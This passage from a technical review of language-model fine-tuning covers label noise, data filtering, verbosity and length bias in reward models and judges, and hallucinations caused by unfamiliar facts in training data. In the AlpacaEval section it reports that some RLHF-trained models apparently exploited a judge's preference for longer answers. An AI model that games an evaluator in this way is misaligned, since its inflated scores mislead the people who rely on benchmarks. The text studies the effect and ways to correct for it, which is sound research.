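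Random errors in comparisons also tend to cancel out. Suppose each judge independently picks the better summary 83% of the time. Two judges will then agree 72% of the time, and the majority vote of three judges will agree with a fourth 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues observed almost the same increase, from 72% to 77% agreement with the researchers, when they took the majority of three labels. They still usually bought one label per pair, because covering more pairs seemed a better use of the money.

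Their attempts to clean the comparisons by filtering generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels that the labellers were unsure about were still worth including, and leaving out the workers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help. The Llama 2 team, by contrast, improved their SFT model by throwing away millions of demonstrations. The projects differ in many ways, but this is what we would expect if noisy comparisons average out and poor demonstrations don't.

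Averaging only works when there is a real difference. Llama 2's annotators chose the better of two answers and rated how much better it was. The team trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety and tested how often each picked the same answer as the annotator.

| Annotator's judgement | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
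| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The reward models did little better than chance on near ties. Annotators also agreed less when the answers were similar, so the models' low accuracy is partly due to nearly random labels.

Training on comparisons is good at removing answers that are plainly worse than others the model already gives, such as a muddled explanation when it also produces clear ones, but poor at choosing between two decent explanations. Progress gets harder once the bad answers have gone, because most of the remaining pairs are close. Comparisons also can't correct a preference that the judges share, such as one for longer answers, because their agreement strengthens that preference in the reward model.

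### Filtering and mixing demonstrations

Developers can also clean up the demonstrations. Djuhera and colleagues used their quality ratings to build a smaller training set from Tulu and SmolTalk. They first tried the method on samples of about 100,000 examples from each dataset.

Their first filter kept only examples with excellent prompts and highly rated answers. Single-turn answers had to score above the median, and multi-turn answers needed full marks. This left 80,000 examples but changed the balance of tasks. Information-seeking questions fell to 12%, from 25% in Tulu and 20% in SmolTalk. The researchers then relaxed the thresholds slightly to recover under-represented tasks, which added 3,000 examples. They applied this second recipe to the full datasets and called the result TuluTalk.

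| Training set for Llama-3.1-8B | Examples | Average of 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu sample | 100,000 | 48.07 |
| SmolTalk sample | 100,000 | 48.88 |
| Filtered for quality only | 80,000 | 48.33 |
| Filtered for quality and task balance | 83,000 | 48.55 |
| All of Tulu | about 940,000 | 50.32 |
| All of SmolTalk | about 1.1 million | 51.38 |
| TuluTalk | 808,000 | 51.62 |

Restoring the missing tasks raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 2.8 points and the score on HumanEval by 2.5. Still, neither filtered sample beat the unfiltered sample of SmolTalk. The full TuluTalk set did, but by only 0.24 points.

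That lead is too small to rely on. The published results for the full datasets give every model identical scores on two benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR, which looks like a copying error. Because the average covers 14 benchmarks, a mistake of 3.4 points on one of them could account for the whole lead. It is safer to conclude that developers can train on a careful selection from both datasets, a quarter smaller than SmolTalk, without lowering the average score.

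The experiment measured accuracy on benchmarks and did not test whether filtering makes explanations clearer. The filter also rated each example separately, so two excellent answers in quite different styles would both pass, and the trained model could still switch between those styles from one prompt to the next. Removing that variation requires a consistent style across the whole dataset. One way to get this is to have a single writer or model produce every answer, but the trained model would then copy that source's weaknesses on every topic.

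### Noise in the prompts

Cleaning the prompts seems to matter less than cleaning the answers. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) damaged the instructions in a set of 122,806 demonstrations using six methods, including deleting words, shuffling a quarter of the words and adding spelling mistakes. They left the answers and any text that the instruction referred to unchanged. They then fine-tuned four base models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, on versions of the set with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions damaged.

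Damaging every training instruction did not obviously harm the largest Llama model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it scored 78.6% after training on damaged instructions and 78.1% after training on clean ones. When the test instructions were damaged too, the scores were 72.8% and 71.4%. On GSM8K, the version trained on damaged instructions scored 82.0% and the version trained on clean ones scored 82.3%.

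The researchers suggest that noise stops a model from relying too heavily on exact phrasing, but some of the gains look more like chance. As the share of damaged instructions rose from none to all, the eight-billion-parameter Llama scored 63.0%, 66.0%, 62.7%, 62.9% and 66.2% on a set of reasoning tasks, which shows little trend. Still, the noise fairly consistently did no serious harm. In a separate test, the same model did slightly better on reasoning and mathematics even after training on instructions with their words completely shuffled.

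The result makes sense because SFT trains the model to predict answers, not prompts. A scrambled instruction usually still shows what the task is, particularly when the text to be summarised or translated follows it. Noise might also weaken the link between how a source phrases its instructions and the style of its answers, although the experiment didn't test that. The result doesn't apply to badly written answers, which the model learns to reproduce.

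### A ban on commas

A small change to the prompt can have a large effect on a trained model's answers. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave chat models 40 ordinary requests, such as explaining how vaccines work, and then repeated them with a trivial restriction. The eight restrictions included bans on commas, bullet points and the word "the". GPT-4o compared each restricted answer with an unrestricted one and scored both on how thoroughly they covered the topic.

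All seven chat models gave less thorough answers, with average losses of 17% to 48%. The researchers also tested the base models for three of them.

| Model | Base model, all restrictions | Chat model, all restrictions | Chat model, no commas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −11% | −17% | −24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −8% | −26% | −31% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +7% | −48% | −71% |

Even a large model, Llama 3.3 70B, lost 35%. Ten human evaluators, who didn't know which answers were restricted, found similar losses. Although the restricted answers were shorter, the evaluators also rated them harder to read, by 9% for Mistral, 15% for Llama and 32% for Qwen.

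The models did better when they answered freely first and then rewrote the answer under the restriction. Llama's rewrites kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when it had to obey the restriction from the start. For example, Qwen's explanation of vaccines shrank from 402 words to 55 when it couldn't use the word "the", but its rewrite of the full explanation was 323 words long.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that chat models rely on a few learned templates for thorough answers, and give minimal answers when a restriction blocks those templates. Restricted and unrestricted answers diverge within the first three tokens. Telling Qwen not to begin with a phrase such as "Certainly!" cut its answers from 448 words to 113 on average, although the rule applied only to the opening.

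This fits the idea that a prompt's wording selects a style of answer. Thorough demonstrations without commas must be very rare, so a ban on commas may point the model towards the short, plain answers in its training data. The team could also predict the length of an answer from a chat model's internal state before it wrote anything, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because two-thirds of the prompts in that test contained a restriction. Restrictions shorten answers, so the predictor may just have detected them.

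The study doesn't show how much of the fragility comes from SFT, because it compares base models with finished chat models and includes no checkpoint from between SFT and preference training. The researchers don't identify which of the seven had preference training, though they note that preference optimisation often follows SFT. They attribute the dependence on opening phrases to RLHF, but they didn't test the two stages separately. Base models' scores also had less room to fall, because their unrestricted answers scored about 6 out of 10, compared with 8 to 9 for the chat models.

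The scoring method made a large difference to the result. When GPT-4o mini rated Llama's answers one at a time, the restrictions seemed to lower quality by only 3.5%. When it compared the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side, the loss in thoroughness was 23%. The restricted answers were accurate and well formed, so the extent of their omissions was clear only in the comparison.

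## Verbosity: where response length comes from

Verbosity is length that adds nothing useful for the reader, such as the padding in answer B of the sky example. A proof that needs 2,000 tokens is long but not verbose. Most of the research measures only length, so a rise in the average could mean more padding, fuller answers or both.

### The learned stopping point

An answer ends when the model samples the end marker, and SFT teaches the model when to sample it. Small differences in the marker's probability have large effects on length. A model that stops after each paragraph with probability one half writes two paragraphs on average, and one that stops with probability one quarter writes four. The ideal SFT model copies the writers' mix of lengths, just as it copies their mix of clear and confusing answers.

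Demonstrations vary widely in length. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) trained models on twelve open datasets, seven of which appear below. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred answers from a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on that dataset over answers from Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Dataset | Source of the answers | Average answer (tokens) | Win rate |
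|---|---|---|---|
| Unnatural Instructions | Davinci-002 | 23.6 | 8.4% |
| Flan V2 | Existing research datasets | 31.2 | 3.2% |
| Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 64.6 | 21.9% |
| Dolly | People | 91.3 | 13.7% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 161.8 | 63.1% |
| Open Assistant 1 | People | 212.5 | 58.1% |
| ShareGPT | Various chat models | 357.8 | 70.5% |

The longest average response length among the datasets is 15 times the shortest. Some of that gap reflects different tasks, but GPT4-Alpaca reuses Alpaca's prompts, and having a different model answer them made the responses 2.5 times as long.

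The win rates also rise with length, and across the trained models they had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in an answer. Stronger models wrote some of the longer datasets, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4 rewards length itself. But Wang and colleagues also had people judge whether each answer was acceptable, meaning that it answered the request without significant errors or repetition. By that standard, a 65-billion-parameter model trained on human data beat a seven-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture that included GPT answers, although the smaller model won in head-to-head comparisons.

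Newer training sets cover a wider range. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA fine-tuned its model on ordinary chat, recorded programming sessions and examples of up to 512,000 tokens. That figure includes the documents in the prompt, so it isn't comparable with the figures in the table. NVIDIA had trouble with tasks in this mixture that pair a very long input with a short answer.

### How training averages the loss

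Training code combines the losses of many answers into one number. If a batch has one answer of 50 tokens and one of 950, averaging over all 1,000 tokens gives the long answer 95% of the weight. Averaging within each answer first and then across answers gives each answer half the weight, so a token in the short answer counts 19 times as much as a token in the long one.

The second method changes the distribution that SFT aims for. Dividing each answer's loss by its length $|y|$ has the same effect as including that answer less often, so the ideal model is no longer the writers' distribution $q$ but

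$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\frac{q(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

Suppose writers answer one prompt with 50 tokens half the time and 950 tokens the other half. If the loss is averaged over all tokens in large batches, the ideal model reproduces that split, and its answers average 500 tokens. If the loss is averaged within each answer first, the ideal model gives the short answer 95% of the time, and the average falls to 95 tokens. The two methods have the same optimum if the prompt makes clear which length the writers would choose. But a real model doesn't reach the optimum, so the loss weighting still affects which answers it learns best.

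NVIDIA's developers found that a single stage of SFT made their model markedly worse at tasks with long inputs and short outputs, so they split SFT into two stages. The first averaged the loss over tokens and taught the model to reason. The second averaged the loss within each conversation, to stop long outputs from dominating it, and the model recovered the lost performance while keeping its reasoning ability. This suggests that how the loss is averaged matters for short answers, but the second stage also used longer training sequences and smaller batches. The developers report performance on the tasks but don't say whether the answers became shorter.

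The same choice arises in RL, where its effect on length is harder to predict. *Part I* (2025), a study of RL techniques for reasoning, explains that per-answer averaging gives short correct answers larger updates, which favours brevity, but penalises long wrong answers too little. A model could therefore become more concise when it is right and more verbose when it is wrong. In SFT, every update makes a demonstration more likely, so only the bias towards brevity applies.

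*Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to choose between brief and long modes of answering. It averages the loss over tokens because averaging per answer would have weakened learning in the long mode, which handles the hardest problems. *What Broke & Why* warns that two runs differing only in the line of code that sets this averaging can end up with one model giving concise answers and the other rambling ones. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a third option, which divides every answer's loss by the same maximum length. Tokens then count equally, so a long answer still has more total influence. These accounts explain the gradients well, but there seems to be no controlled comparison of answer lengths after SFT with each method.

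### Choosing the longest demonstrations

Developers can also change response length by choosing which demonstrations to use. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) selected the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from Alpaca's 52,000. They compared a Llama-2-7B model trained on these examples with one trained on LIMA, a hand-picked set of the same size. GPT-4 preferred the Alpaca-trained model in 46.3% of comparisons and the LIMA-trained model in 28.3%, and the rest were ties.

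A judge biased toward long answers could produce this result regardless of their content. The AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates in the table, which are not adjusted for length, allow a rough check.

| Training data for Llama-2-7B | Win rate | Average answer length, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| All 52,000 Alpaca examples | 2.74% | 1.0 |
| LIMA | 2.74% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 longest Alpaca examples | 3.16% | 3.1 |
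| The same 1,000, rewritten by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.00% | 3.0 |

Tripling the length raised the win rate by less than half a point. Rewriting the same demonstrations nearly doubled the win rate and left the length almost unchanged, so the judge was responding to more than length.

Zhao and colleagues tried several other checks, which vary in strength:

- They blocked the end marker in two rival models until the 150th token, which made their answers about as long. The judges still preferred the model trained on long demonstrations. But a model that has finished and must keep writing will probably pad, so this shows only that padding doesn't win.
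- They doubled the maximum length for their best model, and its average length rose by 38% with no gain in win rate. This mainly extends answers that had failed to stop, so it has the same weakness.
- With Mistral-7B, they used prompts to match lengths, asking a rival model for more paragraphs or their own for fewer words. Their model won at 184 tokens against 197, and at 158 against 143. This is the fairest of the automatic tests, because each model could plan an answer of the right size.
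- They asked people to compare the model with one trained on all of Alpaca and to disregard length. Over 425 judgements, the model trained on long answers won 71.0%.

The evidence supports their claim that the gain wasn't only a length bias in the judges. Long Alpaca answers probably contain more detail and structure for a model to learn from. Selecting by length is a crude way to find them, since GPT-3.5 Turbo gave most of these examples only 3.5 out of 5. It also teaches the model to write long answers in general, which may not suit readers with simple factual questions. None of the tests measured how much of each answer was unnecessary.

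Short demonstrations can leave out reasoning that a model needs later. SFT on the shortest worked solutions quickly improved mathematics scores but led to significantly lower scores after RL. Kang and colleagues explain that these solutions were closer to what the model already wrote, so they were easy to learn but prepared it poorly for harder problems. Many methods for selecting SFT data favour such examples.

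### Length after RLHF

RLHF could reduce verbosity because judges can mark down padding, but the evidence from summarisation is mixed. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, length accounted for about a third of the gap between preference training and SFT. Controlling for length lowered their larger model's win rate against human summaries by only about five points, to roughly 65%, so most of the improvement had other causes. However, the task called for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, which left little room for padding.

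Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three preference datasets whose tasks allowed longer answers: WebGPT (general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). To separate the effect of length from everything else, they grouped answers by length, in bins 20 tokens wide, and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. They also ran PPO without a reward model, rewarding answers only for how close they were to a target length. OpenAI models, standing in for human judges, compared the results with the SFT model's answers.

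| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length after SFT (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| After PPO with a reward model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT with a reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. Length seems to account for less of the gain on Stack, partly because the SFT answers there were already near the maximum length and couldn't grow much.

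The length-only reward did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons. But the judges did not simply prefer longer answers. On WebGPT, the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave 141 tokens and won only 48%. Without the KL penalty, the length-trained model wrote 167 tokens and its win rate fell to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty blocks repetition, which the SFT model rarely produces, so the policy has to lengthen its answers with more descriptive content.

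The team then tried to stop answers from getting longer by tripling the KL coefficient, penalising length, leaving long answers out of the updates or rescaling the reward. Each method failed or worked poorly on at least one dataset, and answers always stayed longer than the SFT model's. But on WebGPT, rescaling the reward cut the average from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges still chose the shorter answers 49% of the time. The roughly 100 extra tokens were close to verbosity in the strict sense, since removing them did not make the answers detectably worse.

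The bias came mainly from the reward models. Within a batch of answers, their scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72, although the preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. When the team balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers had no advantage, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, because it had learned little besides length from those comparisons. A form of data augmentation did better, cutting the correlation from 0.72 to 0.35 without lowering accuracy.

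The solution to the RLHF objective shows how a slight bias can have a large effect. Suppose judges choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the longer answer's reward is then 0.2 higher. If the SFT model produces the two equally often, the optimal policy produces the longer one 88% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.05. Preference training therefore amplifies the majority preference for length, as it does the majority preference for clarity.

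### Length after DPO

DPO follows the same pattern, although it has no explicit reward model. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogues and on the Reddit summaries. Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. The DPO models wrote answers about twice as long on average, and lower values of β gave longer answers. These lengths were well outside the range of the training data, so the preference labels provide no information about quality at those lengths.

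Their remedy subtracts a cost of α per token from the reward. Repeating the derivation of DPO with this new reward gives

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,d_\theta(y_w)-\beta\,d_\theta(y_l)+\alpha|y_w|-\alpha|y_l|\big)$$

When the preferred answer is longer, the new terms attribute part of the preference to length, so the policy learns less from the pair. If α is 0.01 and the answers differ by 100 tokens, the pair's weight at the start of training is 0.27 when the preferred answer is longer and 0.73 when it is shorter, instead of the usual 0.5. The policy therefore learns most from pairs where a judge chose the shorter answer, which are the least likely to reflect a preference for length.

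The penalised models' answers stayed much closer in length to the SFT model's, though they were still slightly longer. Their win rates did not differ significantly from those of ordinary DPO at the same β, even though the judge, GPT-4, tends to favour long answers. When Park and colleagues compared models with equal average lengths, a weak anchor with a length penalty beat a strong anchor without one by nearly 20 points on dialogue and 15 on summaries. Raising β shortens answers, but it also limits improvements unrelated to length.

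*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that the DPO loss is sensitive to length and attributes part of the verbosity to this. Its modified loss, LD-DPO, produced answers that were 10–40% shorter and scored better. SimPO addresses the same sensitivity by averaging log-probability over tokens.

### Correcting the judge

Developers choose methods and settings by their benchmark scores, so a judge that rewards length encourages verbose models even when the training method does not favour length. AlpacaEval, for example, gives 805 instructions to a model and to a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, then uses another copy of GPT-4 Turbo to pick the better answer. Asking the baseline to be concise lowered its score against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 22.9%, while asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

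Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, correct for this by estimating what the judge would have chosen if both answers had been equally long. They fit a regression to the judge's past decisions, which in simplified notation is

$$P(\text{model wins})=\sigma\Big(a_m+b_m\tanh\big(\Delta L/s\big)+c_m\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $a_m$ measures the quality of model $m$ relative to the baseline, and $\gamma_x$ measures how difficult prompt $x$ is for the baseline. $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $b_m$ measures how strongly length affects the result. Because tanh levels off, a very long answer gains little more from its length than a long one does. After fitting the formula, they set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all prompts.

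Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline but writes answers one standard deviation longer, and $b_m$ is 1. The judge prefers its answers 68% of the time, but the corrected score is 50%.

The correction narrowed the range between the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo to 41.9–51.6%. An older GPT-4 with much shorter answers rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. Open models trained with RLHF fell the most, which fits the suspicion that their developers had, knowingly or not, exploited the judge's bias towards longer answers. Across 38 models, the correlation with rankings from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though this increase falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

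The regression removes the effect of length, whether the extra words were padding or useful detail. A model that wins by covering more of the topic will therefore score somewhat lower than it should. Dubois and colleagues also acknowledge that Arena users may themselves respond to surface features, so a score that agrees with their votes may still be biased.

### Asking for a length

Work from 2025 and 2026 often treats length as something to control, since no single length suits every prompt. *Controlled Diversity* (2025) fine-tuned models on prompts that stated a required length. After SFT, the answers came much closer to the requirement with no relevant change in quality, while further preference training had mixed results. The skill didn't carry over to requirements stated as a number of words. SFT can evidently teach a model when to stop if the prompt contains the information it needs.

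Nemotron 3 Super applies the idea to reasoning, with a low-effort mode that lets users ask for less of it. Its developers also removed some verbosity from the demonstrations. For questions about long documents, they generated eight solutions, identified the answer that most of them reached, and kept the solution that reached it with the shortest reasoning. Kang and colleagues warn about choosing the shortest examples across a whole dataset, which tends to select the easiest problems as well. Nemotron's method differs because it compares solutions to the same problem.

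These projects don't show whether penalties or explicit controls work better in ordinary chat, where users rarely state a length. A model still has to infer the right length from the question, and it learns how to do that from the demonstrations and judges.

### Whether fine-tuned models say more per word

The case against long answers would weaken if fine-tuned models put more information into them. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and stories. Cheng, Tian and Xu sampled 100 answers to each of 100 prompts per task and measured the entropy rate, the model's average uncertainty about the next token.

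In base models, longer answers usually had lower entropy rates, as one would expect if the model had started repeating itself. After fine-tuning, the correlation between length and entropy rate rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, all except Llama 3.1 8B on sentence completion. For Qwen3-8B on coding, it went from −0.41 to 0.61, but in stories it stayed slightly negative for two of the three models.

This is evidence against one kind of verbosity, in which an answer becomes more predictable as it goes on. But the entropy rate itself generally fell after fine-tuning, so by the study's own measure, each token of a fine-tuned model's answer usually conveys less. On mathematics, the base Llama's uncertainty at each step was equivalent to an even choice among 5.3 tokens, and the fine-tuned model's to a choice among 1.5.

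Entropy is also a poor guide to usefulness. A model that opens at random with "Great question!" or "Certainly!" adds entropy but no content, while one that always answers a question with the same two clear sentences has zero entropy. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture factual accuracy or what people prefer. They also find that uncertainty about tokens predicts differences in meaning between answers about three times as strongly after fine-tuning, but this variety across many answers to one prompt doesn't help someone reading a single padded answer. Because the study compares base models with finished instruction-tuned ones, it can't separate the effect of SFT from that of any preference training that followed.

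## Correctness: when demonstrations contain what the model does not know

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model. In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman made the influential argument that SFT causes many hallucinations, even when every demonstration is true. His argument concerns questions that a model has to answer from memory, such as who founded a company, rather than tasks such as summarising, where the prompt contains the facts.

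### Schulman's argument

According to The Decoder, Schulman assumes that pretraining stores facts in the model and fine-tuning teaches the model what to do with them. Suppose a demonstration pairs a question about the genre of Star Wars with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the base model already has this fact, SFT teaches it to answer with facts it has stored.

Demonstration writers draw on their own knowledge and can't see what the model knows. A writer might ask for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and answer "Solo". If that fact wasn't in the pretraining text, SFT still trains the model to give a confident answer. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describes two possible results. The model may memorise this one answer, which is harmless but not very useful. Or it may generalise and learn to make up an answer of the right type whenever it lacks the fact.

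SFT can also teach a model to withhold answers it could give, if the demonstrations respond to those questions with "I don't know". Goldberg expects this when developers train one model on another's answers, because the two models' knowledge differs.

Schulman and Goldberg conclude that developers need RL, because made-up answers will usually score badly. A reader of Goldberg's post objected that SFT normally updates all of a model's parameters, so it could add the missing fact, as pretraining does. The argument therefore depends on how easily SFT adds facts and what else changes when it does.

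### What the demonstrations teach about 100 questions

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and always guesses wrong on the other 40. Suppose also that SFT uses similar questions, that the model copies the pattern of the demonstrations perfectly, and that what the demonstration writers know is unrelated to what the model knows.

| Demonstrations | Right answers | Wrong answers | "I don't know", but it knew | "I don't know", correctly |
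|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers answer everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Writers know 80% and admit ignorance of the rest | 48 | 32 | 12 | 8 |
| "I don't know" for a random 40% | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 |
| "I don't know" exactly where the model lacks the answer | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The problem remains even when writers admit ignorance. In the second row they do so one time in five, but the model can't predict which questions they would have found hard, so it learns to abstain at the same rate whether or not it could answer correctly.

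The last row also requires the model to recognise which answers it knows. If it judged this correctly 90% of the time, it would give 54 right answers and 4 wrong ones, withhold 6 answers that it knew, and correctly abstain on the other 36 questions. Schulman thought models could make this judgement, at least for simple questions.

### Guesses that copy the demonstrations

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested something close to the last two rows. Their hypothesis is that a model can reduce its loss on unfamiliar demonstrations without learning the facts, by learning which answers are common among them. The best guess of this kind is

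$$P_{\text{unf}}(y)=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\in\text{unfamiliar}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the target answer in demonstration $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. In SFT, the solution gives each answer its share of the unfamiliar demonstrations. If 10 of 40 unfamiliar questions about birthplaces have the answer "London", the model will guess London a quarter of the time when it doesn't know.

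In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the letters A to D. In another, half were B and half were C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, each model's predictions approached the distribution of answers to unfamiliar questions in its training set.

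They also used TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. When the answer in the unfamiliar demonstrations was "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that answer to unfamiliar test questions. When the same number of "I don't know" labels was assigned at random, its behaviour no longer depended on how familiar the question was.

These results support Schulman's claim about what SFT teaches a model to do when it lacks an answer. They come from one small model fine-tuned for a single task at a time. The researchers say that partly familiar questions, which are common in real use, need more study.

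### Fine-tuning on new facts

Unfamiliar demonstrations could also damage what the model already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. They prompted the model 170 times with each question, varying the worked examples in the prompt, and classed the 36% of facts it never got right as unknown.

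The researchers built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, then tested the models on separate questions. The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 epochs, the models had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. With training stopped there, removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference to test accuracy. After 50 epochs, the models had learned everything, and a larger share of unknown facts meant lower test accuracy.

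A simple formula described the results well:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Accuracy is in per cent, $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and the two $N$s count the known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far. If half of the facts in the set are unknown, learning all of that half lowers the predicted accuracy by about 4.2 points. In the actual run with such a set, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

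The researchers also trained models on one category of fact at a time. The table shows how these models did on test questions that the base model had consistently answered correctly.

| Facts in the training set | Best stopping point | After 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model always right | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Base model sometimes right | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Base model right only in random samples | 95.0% | 73.5% |
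| Unknown | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The training set in the second row gave the best accuracy on the whole test, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for the set in the first row. So training a model only on the facts it knows best is not ideal either. The model seems to need practice at retrieving facts it is less sure of.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the main experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), using newer but still small models, Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They trained the models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The smallest model's accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Training on known facts alone caused no such decline.

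### A habit of guessing, or interference

Gekhman and colleagues found that the damage spread to unrelated kinds of question. A model that learned where unfamiliar places are could become worse at naming the founders of organisations. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had learned to give ungrounded answers in general, as Schulman predicted.

Kaplan and colleagues propose instead that the cause is new facts overwriting old ones stored in a similar way. They invented places, assigned each to a real country and trained the model on these facts. Some names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the cause were a general habit of guessing, both kinds of name should do similar damage, because the model knew none of these facts.

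With 10,000 invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points when the invented places had realistic names and by 2.1 when they had identifiers. It fell by 7.2 points when the names had one random piece mixed in and by 3.8 when they had two. With a million invented places, it fell by 39 points for realistic names and by at most 4 for identifiers.

The researchers explain this with a simple model of memory. Each place has a vector $k$, each country has a vector $u$, and a country's score for a place depends on how well the vectors match. Learning that a new place is in country $a$ changes the score of country $y$ for an old place by

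$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average country vector under the model's current prediction. If Bergadena is in Greece and its vector resembles Milan's, training also pushes Milan towards Greece. An identifier's vector overlaps less with Milan's, so the push is weaker. The theory predicts which names do more damage, but not how much.

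This is good evidence that interference causes much of the forgetting. It doesn't fully rule out a learned habit of guessing, because the model could learn to guess only about names that look like the invented ones, and real cities look more like "Bergadena" than like an identifier. The experiment also measures mistakes on facts the model once knew. Schulman worried mainly about facts it never knew, and the experiments by Kang, Wallace and colleagues are more relevant to those.

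Kaplan and colleagues tested a remedy suggested by the interference account. They first trained a model on known facts for one epoch and froze a copy. They then trained the model on all the facts, with a KL penalty for diverging from the copy, much as in RLHF. The loss of known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new ones. Updating only the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, also protected the known facts but prevented the model from learning new ones.

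They then tested both methods on 15,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, using the smallest Qwen model.

| Training | Known facts answered correctly at the end | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Ordinary SFT | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| SFT with the KL penalty | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| SFT on attention layers only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

Ordinary SFT left the model only 2.5 points below the base model, so a typical instruction set may do much less damage than one half of which is facts the model does not know.

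### Imitating a better-informed source

Developers often use a stronger model to write demonstrations, which should widen the gap between what the demonstrations contain and what the model being trained knows. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) examined open models trained to imitate proprietary ones such as ChatGPT. Imitation improved their style and their ability to follow instructions, but did little for factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Crowd workers still had trouble telling the imitations from the originals. Those models are now old, but the study shows why a high win rate in general chat doesn't prove that a model has learned its teacher's facts.

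Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *FLAME*. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies, some from memory and some with access to retrieved documents. They then trained the same model on each set, with 500 people as subjects for training and 183 for testing. FActScore automatically measures the percentage of a biography's claims that are correct.

| Model | FActScore | Wrong claims per biography |
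|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 39.1 | 22.0 |
| Base model, with documents | 55.4 | 15.9 |
| SFT on biographies from memory | 37.9 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with documents | 35.7 | 23.7 |
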